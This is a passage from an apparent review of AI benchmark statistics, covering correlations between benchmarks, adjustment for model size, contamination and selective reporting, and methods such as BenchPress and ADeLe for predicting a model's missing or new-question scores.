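In those remainders, GSM8K (school arithmetic) correlated with HumanEval (programming) at 0.53, and MATH (competition mathematics) correlated with GPQA Diamond (graduate science) at 0.59. The same pairs stood out when Krakauer removed the time trend instead, at 0.90 and 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the lowest correlation, at 0.47. With 19 models, this pattern is only suggestive.

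### Model size

Researchers usually know how many parameters openly released models have, so they can adjust for size directly. Kearns did this for 4,395 models. For each of his 19 tasks, he fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of model size, with a floor at the score that guessing would produce. Size explained between 12% of the variation in scores, on a logic puzzle about who is lying, and 52%, on a task that asks for humorous alterations of names. After this adjustment, the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48.

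He then built size into the factor analysis itself, in what he calls the structured capabilities model:

$$f_{mk} = w_k \log n_m + u_{mk}, \qquad x_{mb} = \sum_k \lambda_{bk} f_{mk} + e_{mb}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of parameters in model $m$, and $f_{mk}$ is its level on capability $k$. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that capability grows with size, and $u_{mk}$ is the part that size doesn't explain. The second equation is ordinary factor analysis, where $x_{mb}$ is the model's score on task $b$, transformed by a version of the logit that allows for guessing. Size therefore affects scores only through the capabilities, and each task has its own error $e_{mb}$.

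Kearns concludes that the dominant general factor found in earlier work, including Ilić and Gignac's, is best understood as a stand-in for size, but his own results support a weaker claim. Size explained only about half the variation in the dominant factor in the raw scores ($R^2$ = 0.47). In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, almost exactly the same shares as the change of scale had produced without any information about size. Adding size improved the measures that favor simple models but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit.

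He also hid each task in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the models with the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for principal components, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.64$). Predictions from model size alone had an error of 3.56. The other tests predicted scores much better than size did, which suggests that the general factor reflects more than size.

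Whether to adjust for size depends on the decision. If a company has trained a much larger model of the same kind, the correlation that comes from size is useful because size is what has changed. It doesn't help when choosing between two models of equal size, or when judging a model whose developer has only added specialised training.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reach a compatible result on the same public leaderboard, with over 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They estimated how steadily performance rises with size by comparing the square of the average slope with the variation in slopes between groups of models:

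$$R = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average slope and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the slopes. For ordinary benchmark scores, $R$ was 0.53, so the spread of the slopes was almost as large as their average. For the general factor, $R$ was 0.97. The figures come from different statistical models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that they aren't directly interchangeable, but the general factor clearly tracks size more steadily than raw scores do.

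The skills specific to each benchmark mostly did not follow model size. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction training, scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. They scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, though this effect was less stable. Instruction training was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused these differences, but they fit the idea that developers can shift particular skills in different directions while the general factor still largely determines average scores.

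The thousands of models on this leaderboard also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would, because many are variants of a few base models that have been retrained, compressed or merged with one another. Hardy and colleagues allow for this by grouping models by contributor. The contributor explained about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. The contributor effect covers everything that differs between sources, such as training data and tuning, much of which nobody has documented.

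### What the test questions share

Hardy and colleagues tested six explanations of why answers to individual questions correlate. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which factors may affect which questions, then checks how well the correlations implied by those factors match the real ones. Fitting thousands of questions at once is impractical, so they repeated the analysis on many random subsets.

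| Assumed structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
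| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The prediction figure is the probability that the fitted model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The most flexible structure fitted the correlations best but predicted new answers badly, which suggests that it had fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure with a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors.

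Reporting each benchmark as a separate skill, as some leaderboards do, implicitly assumes the structure in the first row, which fit the data worst. All six structures underestimated how strongly answers to questions from different benchmarks were correlated.

That surplus may not reflect ability. When the team shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark labels explain only part of which questions go together. Pairs of questions also stayed correlated after the team accounted for the general and specific factors, whereas standard scoring assumes that no such correlation remains (local independence). Shared tendencies, such as how a model handles a certain answer format, could produce these leftover correlations. When those tendencies affect two benchmarks, they raise the correlation between them.

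Dependence between questions also makes a test less precise. If every pair of questions on a 200-question test has a leftover correlation of 0.02, the total score is about as noisy as that of a test with 40 independent questions.

This matters most at the top of a ranking. Rankings by the general factor and by the published leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% were also in the top 10% by the general factor, but only one was in the top 1% by both. So a correlation across thousands of models can be high and still be little help in identifying the best of the leading ones.

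Some tests that correlate are plainly similar in content. Among Kearns's tasks, the highest correlation, 0.93, was between two that both ask a model to recall attributes of items in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and the puzzle about liars. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. It describes this partly as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. The data came from the same leaderboard that Zhu used, so the two studies don't independently confirm a general factor.

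### Saturation, contamination and missing scores

Saturation usually lowers a correlation. On a 200-question test where models get about 95% right, chance in the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the models' true scores also differ by about 1.5 points, half the variation is noise. A true correlation of 0.8 with some perfectly precise test would then appear as

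$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.57$$

The reverse can happen in a sample that mixes old and new models. If two tests are saturated, the new models all score near the top of both, and the old ones score lower. Those two clusters can give a Pearson correlation close to 1, even though neither test separates the new models from one another.

The problem is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A benchmark can be saturated even when scores are not near 100%.

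Contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data, can raise or lower the correlation between scores. If it raises every model's score by the same amount, it changes neither the ranking nor the correlation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that this is roughly what happens. The study checked its measure of contamination on 74 models deliberately trained on known amounts of leaked material. It then compared the standard ranking of 47 public models with one that controlled for leakage by paraphrasing questions. The rank correlation was 0.997, and only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed well-supported uneven contamination.

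*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a very different case among four recent base models (models that have not yet had instruction training). With no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. Giving no credit is a harsh correction, since a model might have solved some of those questions anyway, and four models are too few to show how common the problem is. But the reassuring study tested four older benchmarks on public models, and its result may not carry over to newer models whose developers differ in how carefully they filter their data.

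When leakage raises some models' scores on one test, it weakens that test's correlation with the others. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated this by adding 10% or 20% of a benchmark's score range to the scores of randomly chosen models, which made that benchmark harder to predict from the rest. But if the same models have seen the answers to many tests, all their scores rise together. Leakage then produces a correlation, as release date does in the invented example, but this correlation is no evidence of how the models would do on new questions.

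Selective reporting is the hardest of the three to correct, because the evidence is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark and found that for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result. If developers leave out a test whenever a model does worse on it than its other scores would suggest, the published scores make models look more consistent than they are, and the correlation is too high. Selection can also make the correlation too low. If a model gets into the table only by doing well on at least one of two tests, models that are weak at both disappear, and those that remain tend to be strong at one and weaker at the other.

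*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to measure whether better or worse results are more likely to be reported in a public archive of machine-learning results, by modelling both the scores and the chance that someone reports them. For one pair of image-recognition tests, the estimated correlation between reporting and unexplained performance was 0.87, meaning that surprisingly good results were more likely to appear. For machine translation it was −0.90, meaning that they were less likely to appear. In eight of the 13 fits, the estimate reached the limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data could not determine the correlation. The paper presents the exercise as a warning, not as an estimate.

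To correct for missing scores, researchers would need something, such as a page limit, that affects whether developers report a result but not how good the result is. They could instead run every model on every test, as Maimon and colleagues did, but this is far more expensive when the tasks are long.

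## Predicting a model's missing scores from the ones it has

Using one test as a proxy for another means filling in a missing entry in a table of models' scores. We can check how well this works by hiding known scores and trying to predict them from the rest.

Predicting held-out scores is a stricter test than computing a correlation, because the held-out scores play no part in the fitting, while a correlation describes the same scores it is computed from. The prediction error is in points, so analysts can compare it with the accuracy a decision needs and with the error of a simple guess, such as the average score of all the other models on that test.

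The strictness of the exercise depends on which scores the researcher hides. If the hidden scores are scattered across the table, the method can still use scores from later models and from close relatives of the target model. A developer with a new model has only older models to go by. The researcher can imitate that situation most closely by removing every model released after the target and hiding all but a few of the target's scores.

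### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) made an early attempt to predict some of a model's scores from others. Scaling laws usually describe how performance grows as a developer trains a series of increasingly large models, but Ruan and colleagues used existing models. They used component analysis to reduce a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few capability measures, then fitted a separate regression from those measures to each skill they wanted to predict. They also tested whether regressions fitted to weaker models could predict the performance of stronger ones.

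Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, point out that this method needs a nearly complete table. Fewer than 5% of the scores were missing from the benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used, and their largest attempt to fill in missing scores covered two agentic tests and 22 models. Public tables of frontier models have many more gaps, because each developer reports a different selection of tests.

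### How BenchPress fills in a table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, a method for these sparse tables. They started with the launch documents of a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, added every competitor those documents mentioned, and took more scores from public leaderboards. In May 2026 their table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with only 7.6% of the cells filled.

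They then kept one setting for each model and one version of each benchmark, since near-copies would have made the task trivial. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. Other cut-offs gave typical errors between 3.8 and 4.9 points, so the results don't depend much on this choice.

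The method assumes that the table has a low rank, meaning a few patterns are enough to rebuild it. In a table of rank 1, each model and each benchmark has one number, and every score is the product of the two. In a table of rank 2, each has two numbers, and every score is the sum of two products. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different ranks with a standard completion method, and rank 2 predicted hidden scores best. Higher ranks did worse, presumably because they fitted noise.

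They also looked at small blocks of the table with no missing scores. Two components explained 91% to 98% of the variance in each block, but this is weaker support for rank 2 than it sounds because the blocks are tiny. The block with the most models has only four benchmarks, and the one with the most benchmarks has only six models. In a block of four benchmarks, the two largest components would explain at least half the variance even if the tests were unrelated. The first component alone explained 78% to 90%, and the second added 6 to 13 percentage points.

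BenchPress first converts the percentage scores with the logit, to spread out those near the floor and the ceiling, and then standardizes each benchmark. On that scale, the prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all known scores, $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average and $\bar{x}_b$ is the benchmark's average. The two differences in brackets are the offsets for the model and the benchmark. The $u$s are the model's levels on two factors, and the $v$s measure how much the benchmark depends on each factor.

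Standardizing gives every benchmark an average of zero, so the terms $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}_b$ vanish. The prediction is then the model's average standardized score plus a correction made of two products. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's final predictor therefore uses three numbers for each model (its average and its levels on the two factors), although they write that two numbers largely determine a model's scores.

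BenchPress finds the $u$s and $v$s by alternating least squares. It holds the $v$s fixed and finds the best $u$s for each model, then holds the $u$s fixed and finds the best $v$s for each benchmark, and repeats. A penalty on large values ($\lambda = 0.1$) stops a model with few scores from getting extreme $u$s.

The following example uses invented numbers. A new model has scores on tests P, Q and R, and someone wants to estimate its score on test T. Scores on P, Q and R each have a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale. The example leaves out the second factor to keep the arithmetic short.

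| Known test | Score | Logit | Average logit of all models | Standardized score | Remainder $r$ | Factor weight $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 1.39 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Q | 60% | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| R | 30% | −0.85 | −1.65 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The model's average standardized score is 0.80, and the remainder is what is left of each score after subtracting that average. The model does better on P and worse on Q than its overall level suggests. The factor level that best fits these remainders, allowing for the penalty, is

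$$u = \frac{\sum r v}{\sum v^2 + \lambda} = \frac{0.40}{0.50 + 0.10} \approx 0.67$$

Suppose test T has a factor weight of 0.3. The correction is then 0.67 × 0.3, or 0.20, and the predicted standardized score is 1.00. If T has an average logit of −0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.80, this converts back to a logit of 0.20, or a score of 55%. A guess from T's average alone would have been 35%. Adding the model's general level would have raised it to 51%, and the correction for the model's profile adds the other four points.

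### How accurate the predictions were

In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them. The median absolute error was 4.63 points. They also tested other methods on the same hidden scores.

| Method | Median absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Average of the other models on that benchmark | 10.0 |
| The same, adjusted for the model's overall strength | 8.2 |
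| Ruan and colleagues' method, using the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with the names of models and benchmarks removed | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with names visible | 3.5 |

Adjusting for overall strength removes only about a third of the gap between the lazy guess and BenchPress. The adjustment is crude, and a better one would probably remove more, but the result suggests that a model's pattern of scores holds a good deal of information beyond its overall strength. Ruan and colleagues' method did worse than BenchPress on this table, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos say it is the better choice for predicting a strong model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

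GPT-5.5 predicted scores from those of five similar models. Its advantage when given the names may come from information about what the tests measure, or just from memorized published scores.

An error in points is hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as guessing each benchmark's median. On a table built from HELM, the collection that Burnell and colleagues had analyzed, BenchPress had an error of 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for the median guess. That is a 30% reduction, smaller than the 54% on the main table. On Every Eval Ever, a community archive of test results, BenchPress cut the error from 7.00 to 2.89. On a version of the main table updated to August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its error was 4.43.

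Many decisions depend only on how models rank. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark where at least one of the two scores was predicted. BenchPress ordered 92.1% of pairs correctly when the real scores differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of all pairs that were not tied. It was worse at identifying the best models. The predicted top tenth of models on a benchmark typically contained 72% of the real top tenth.

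### Starting from a handful of tests

To find a few tests from which a developer could infer the rest, Zeng and Papailiopoulos added benchmarks one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions; the Codeforces rating for competitive programming; MMLU-Pro; and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. With those five scores known, the median error over the whole table was 3.93 points. With five cheaper tests instead, it was 4.55 points.

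The pair chose the five benchmarks because they worked well on this table and then measured the error on the same table, so the 3.93 is not a held-out estimate. They acknowledge this and recommend choosing again whenever the table changes. They also counted the five known scores as perfect predictions. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so a model with all five would have 16% of its errors set to zero. The median of all its errors would then be roughly the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict.

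A stricter trial used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. For each model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, then gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random. The median prediction error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The improvement from one score to five is mostly real, but the 2.57 is too flattering, because the revealed scores again count as errors of zero. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table. With ten of them revealed, the median of its 21 errors is simply the smallest of the eleven real ones, and the reported figure is 0.5 points. Revealed scores distort the result least for models that have many scores:

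| Model | Scores in the table | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

For the first three models, going from five known scores to ten reduced the prediction error by only about a point. For a new model with ten known scores, an error of four to six points is a more realistic expectation than 2.57 points.

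### What makes a prediction fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed different kinds of evidence from the table and measured how the prediction error changed. A benchmark became harder to predict when few models had scores on it, and when the table no longer included any other benchmark that correlated with it at 0.85 or more. Benchmarks with widely varying scores were also harder to predict, since predictions can miss by more.

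Predictions for a model were less accurate when few of its scores were known, or when all other models with very similar profiles were removed from the table. Predictions for the newest third of models were worse when BenchPress learned from the oldest third instead of the middle third. Errors were also larger for weaker models and for those that don't reason at length. The typical error was about 40 times larger for the model that was hardest to predict than for the easiest.

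BenchPress predicts a model's scores well when the table already contains similar models, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that it is unreliable when the table has none. This is a weakness for safety work, because a model trained heavily on one specialised skill may be unlike any other in the table.

For 43 benchmarks, the pair deleted every other test in the same category, such as all the other mathematics tests, and found no detectable difference in how well they could predict the hidden scores. Epoch AI found that tests in the same category correlate more closely, but with 133 benchmarks in the table, tests from other categories can usually make up for the missing ones. The categories are also loose. "Agentic and tool use", for example, includes both CyberGym and simulated airline customer service. The result shows that predicting a score doesn't require tests from the same category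 when many other scores are available, but it doesn't show that a single mathematics test can replace a coding test.

High correlations between benchmarks can also mislead, because some are based on very few models. In the table, 127 of the 132 benchmarks correlate at 0.85 or more with at least one other, and the median correlation between a benchmark and its best match is 0.97. GDPval, which tests professional work, appears to predict WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the web, with a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this reflects the sample, because all five are frontier models and the strongest of them tends to lead on every benchmark.

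Chance accounts for much of the correlation in such cases. With five shared models, two unrelated tests have a correlation of at least 0.97 in size, positive or negative, about 0.6% of the time. Someone who searches a hundred candidate tests, all unrelated to the target and independent of each other, would find a correlation that strong nearly half the time.

### Coding and CyberGym on the second factor

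Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that all 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign and similar size on the first component of the completed table, so this component works much like a general factor. The tests at opposite ends of the second component are of different kinds.

| | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | MRCR v1 (long documents); BigCodeBench, RepoQA and MBPP+ (code); the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | xbench-DeepSearch and BrowseComp-ZH (web search); HMMT February 2026 and AIME 2026 (mathematics contests); CyberGym |
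| Models | Llama 4 Maverick and four Claude models: 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.4 and four small models: GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Ministral 8B |

Several coding tests therefore lie near one end and CyberGym near the other. If this pattern holds, a model that does better on those coding tests than its general level suggests will tend to do worse on CyberGym than that level suggests. A coding score alone would then be a biased guide to cyber skill, and the direction of the bias would depend on the model's relative strengths.

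The contrast between cyber and coding skill is relative to a model's overall level, as with Burnham's second component, so a generally stronger model should still score higher on both.

The factor may, at least in part, separate older tests from newer ones rather than coding from cyberoffense. The tests at CyberGym's end include two mathematics contests held in 2026, while the coding tests at the other end are older. Developers tend to report older tests for older models and newer tests for newer ones, and four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models released between October 2024 and August 2025. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed the factor after BenchPress had filled in the missing 77% of the table, so the contrast may also depend on predicted scores.

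Burnham's analysis gives a further reason for caution. His second component also had several Claude models at one end and mathematics at the other. But his tests of multi-step computer tasks were at the Claude end, whereas here the agentic search tests are at the opposite end. The two results don't contradict each other, because these are different kinds of agentic work, but they show how much the meaning of a second factor depends on which tests are in the table. A more direct check would be to hide only the CyberGym scores, predict them with and without the coding tests in the table, and compare the errors.

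### Choosing which tests to run

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* examined how to choose a few informative tests, using eleven tables of scores and evaluating each choice on models that weren't used to make it. Its simple linear predictor needs only the correlations between tests, and it worked very well on complete tables. On MMLU's 57 subjects, with scores for more than 5,000 models, five chosen subjects explained 92% of the variation in the others, compared with 89% for five random subjects, so the choice made little difference.

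An earlier BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, gave a very different result. According to the estimated correlations, five well-chosen benchmarks should have explained about 76% of the variation in the rest. On held-out models the $R^2$ was −0.085, slightly worse than always predicting the average. No method of choosing the five benchmarks did significantly better than picking them at random. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks for anyone to estimate the correlations well.

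With this linear predictor, the rule that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used to pick their five benchmarks amounts to the one that produced the $R^2$ of −0.085. That is good reason to think that their median error of 3.93 points would be higher for models outside the table. It doesn't refute their figure, because the tables and predictors differ and because a few large misses can sharply lower $R^2$ without changing the median.

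The paper also shows that a test's scores can be easy to predict from other tests without being much use for predicting them. In a table pooled from nine leaderboards, the other tests together seemed to explain 95% of the variation in Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test graded by a language model. Arena-Hard-Auto alone explained only 17% of the variation in the others, while MMLU's astronomy exam alone explained 53%.

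In another check, tests chosen without considering a particular group of tests predicted scores on that group no better than randomly chosen tests did. Anyone choosing proxies for cyber skill therefore has to include cyber tests among the targets, which requires cyber scores for a fair number of earlier models.

Better algorithms may help somewhat on sparse tables. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables with missing entries, then applied it unchanged to film ratings, economic data and benchmark scores. With 15 selected benchmarks, it explained more variation than kernel ridge regression, a standard flexible method, on the BenchPress table and the pooled table. It explained less on MMLU and on a well-filled table of text-embedding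 models. The best fifteen methods that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared all had median errors between 4.62 and 4.67 points, which suggests that the shortage of shared scores limits accuracy more than the choice of method does.

### From a capability index to a time horizon

Most of the hidden scores so far were percentages on tests that resemble one another. METR's time horizon is harder to predict because it measures task length. In Ho and colleagues' validation, the ECI predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the median single benchmark.

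The square root of $1 - R^2$ gives the typical error as a share of the original spread. This share is 39% for the index and 62% for the median benchmark. If the horizons in a sample have a standard deviation of three doublings (a factor of eight), the index would leave a typical error of about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.2. The median benchmark would leave a factor of about 3.6. If the index predicted a horizon of one hour, a real value of 27 minutes or two and a quarter hours would not be unusual.

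The index probably does better because it averages out the peculiarities of single tests and keeps rising after any one of them has saturated. But both the index and the horizon rise with release date, so release date alone would also predict horizons to some extent. The index adds only the accuracy it gains over that simpler prediction, which could be a good deal less than 0.85 suggests.

### Whether an error of 4.6 points is small

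An error of 4.6 points is fairly small compared with the noise in the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test with identical prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and running it with different software can change it by more than 5. No method can predict scores much more accurately than people can measure them. A prediction this accurate may be enough for a developer to skip an expensive test when they only want to know roughly how well a half-trained model performs.

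The median error doesn't measure how far off the worse half of the predictions are, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated intervals meant to contain the real score 90% of the time. These were about 27 points wide. If the errors followed a bell curve with a median of 4.63 points, the intervals would be about 23 points wide, so large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve.

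Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards once a model passes 50% on some test, and BenchPress predicts 42%. A 27-point interval around that prediction runs from 28.5% to 55.5%, so the model may already be above 50% and the developer has to run the test. If the prediction were 20%, the developer could skip the test, provided that the model resembles those in the table.

BenchPress has a second predictor that estimates the likely error of each prediction from the amount of relevant data and the disagreement between methods. Among the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. These estimates help in deciding which tests to skip. But the reliable predictions mostly draw on many similar models and tests, which are unlikely to exist for the first model to acquire a dangerous skill.

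Errors in percentage points also look deceptively small when scores are low. If a method predicts that a model will reproduce 2% of the security flaws in a cyber test and the model reproduces 6.6%, the error is 4.6 points, but the model succeeded more than three times as often as predicted.

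## Predicting success from what a task demands

BenchPress treats a benchmark as a column of scores, so it can't predict results on a new test that has no scores yet. An alternative is to rate each question by the abilities it requires and each model by the level it reaches on each ability. Comparing the two gives a prediction even for a question that no model has tried.

### Item response theory

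The idea comes from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT), from which Epoch AI took the ECI's formula, applies it to single questions, or items. For a test-taker of ability $\theta$ and a question of difficulty $b$, the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $a$ is the slope. The usual version for two abilities adds them up, with a weight for each:

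$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)$$

In an invented example, model M has a level of 4 in programming and 1 in security knowledge, and model N has 2 and 3. Repairing an ordinary bug depends only on programming (weights 1 and 0, with $d = 2$). Exploiting a security flaw depends on both (weights 0.5 and 1, with $d = 3$).

| Task | Sum for M | M's chance | Sum for N | N's chance |
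|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a bug | 4 − 2 = 2 | 88% | 2 − 2 = 0 | 50% |
| Exploit a flaw | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 | 50% | 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 | 73% |

M is better at the first task and N at the second. A single ability can't explain this result, because the model with more of it would be more likely to succeed at both.

Adding abilities together lets a strength make up for a weakness. Another version works out the chance of success on each ability separately, then multiplies the chances. If exploiting the flaw takes level 2 in both abilities, M's chance is 0.88 × 0.27, or 24%, and N's is 0.50 × 0.73, or 37%. However good M becomes at programming, its chance can't exceed 27% unless its security knowledge improves. In the adding version, enough programming skill would bring M's chance close to 100%.

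Analysts usually estimate model abilities and question difficulties together, from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. In one Stanford AIMS Lab example, the table has 48 models and 12,257 questions from MMLU-Pro. A question has no difficulty value until models have answered it, so standard item response theory (IRT) can't predict success on a new question.

### How ADeLe rates tasks

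Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this problem by rating each question's demands before any model answers it. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. A separate nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

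Each scale has a written rubric describing levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. In the preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the scales with a well-known psychology problem. Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This problem might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

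GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, Zhou and colleagues compared them with the consensus of five people who rated a sample of the questions. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. By the index's standard formula, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 of a level, which is large on a six-level scale. The index can also be high just because most questions are at the same level, as they are for understanding other minds, where most are at 0.

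The ratings also show what benchmarks require. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions averaged at least level 2 on that scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1. By this rule, each of the 20 benchmarks either failed to measure what its designers claimed or also measured something else. The questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning varied more in the knowledge of applied and social science they required than in the logical reasoning. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and a benchmark whose questions all required the same level of an ability would not count as measuring it.

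A comparison of four "reasoning" benchmarks doesn't depend on those cut-offs. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH (olympiad mathematics), 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH's hard half. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH questions but a good deal of scientific knowledge. Anyone who used one of these tests as a proxy for another because both are labelled "reasoning" could have been wrong by up to 77 points.

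### From ratings to a model's profile

To find a model's level on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by their rating on that scale. At each level, they keep only questions rated no higher on any other scale, so a failure is probably due to the demand being measured. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

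For Llama 3.1 405B and natural science, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability estimate of 4.3. The model answered 62% of them correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3. Adding other models to the study doesn't change the estimate either, though it can change estimates from ordinary IRT and the ECI.

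The profiles are least reliable for the strongest models. Few questions are at level 5, and some models answer more than half of them correctly, so the level at which their success would fall to 50% lies beyond the data. The team makes the curve fall by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and giving it half the total weight in the fit. An ability score above 5 therefore depends partly on that choice.

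Across 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, knowledge levels mostly rose with model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these. This suggests that different changes to a model improve different abilities, but the comparison was between finished models, which differ in more than one way.

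The scales are too coarse for some of the comparisons that matter most in safety work. One knowledge scale covers mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science, so a profile can't distinguish a model that is strong in software security from one that is strong in number theory. The questions are also all text, and few require a model to act over many steps.

### Predicting answers to new questions

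Zhou and colleagues train a predictor, called an assessor, for each model. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes a question's 19 numbers and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly, based on how the model did on other rated questions. They compare it with two assessors that work from the question's wording, one using numerical summaries of the words (embeddings) and the other using a fine-tuned Llama model.

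AUROC, the measure of accuracy, is again the probability of rating a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages below give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly.

| What the assessor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
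| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings have no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they help when the test is new, which is when a proxy is needed. The other assessors probably do worse on new tests because they learn features of the wording that don't carry over.

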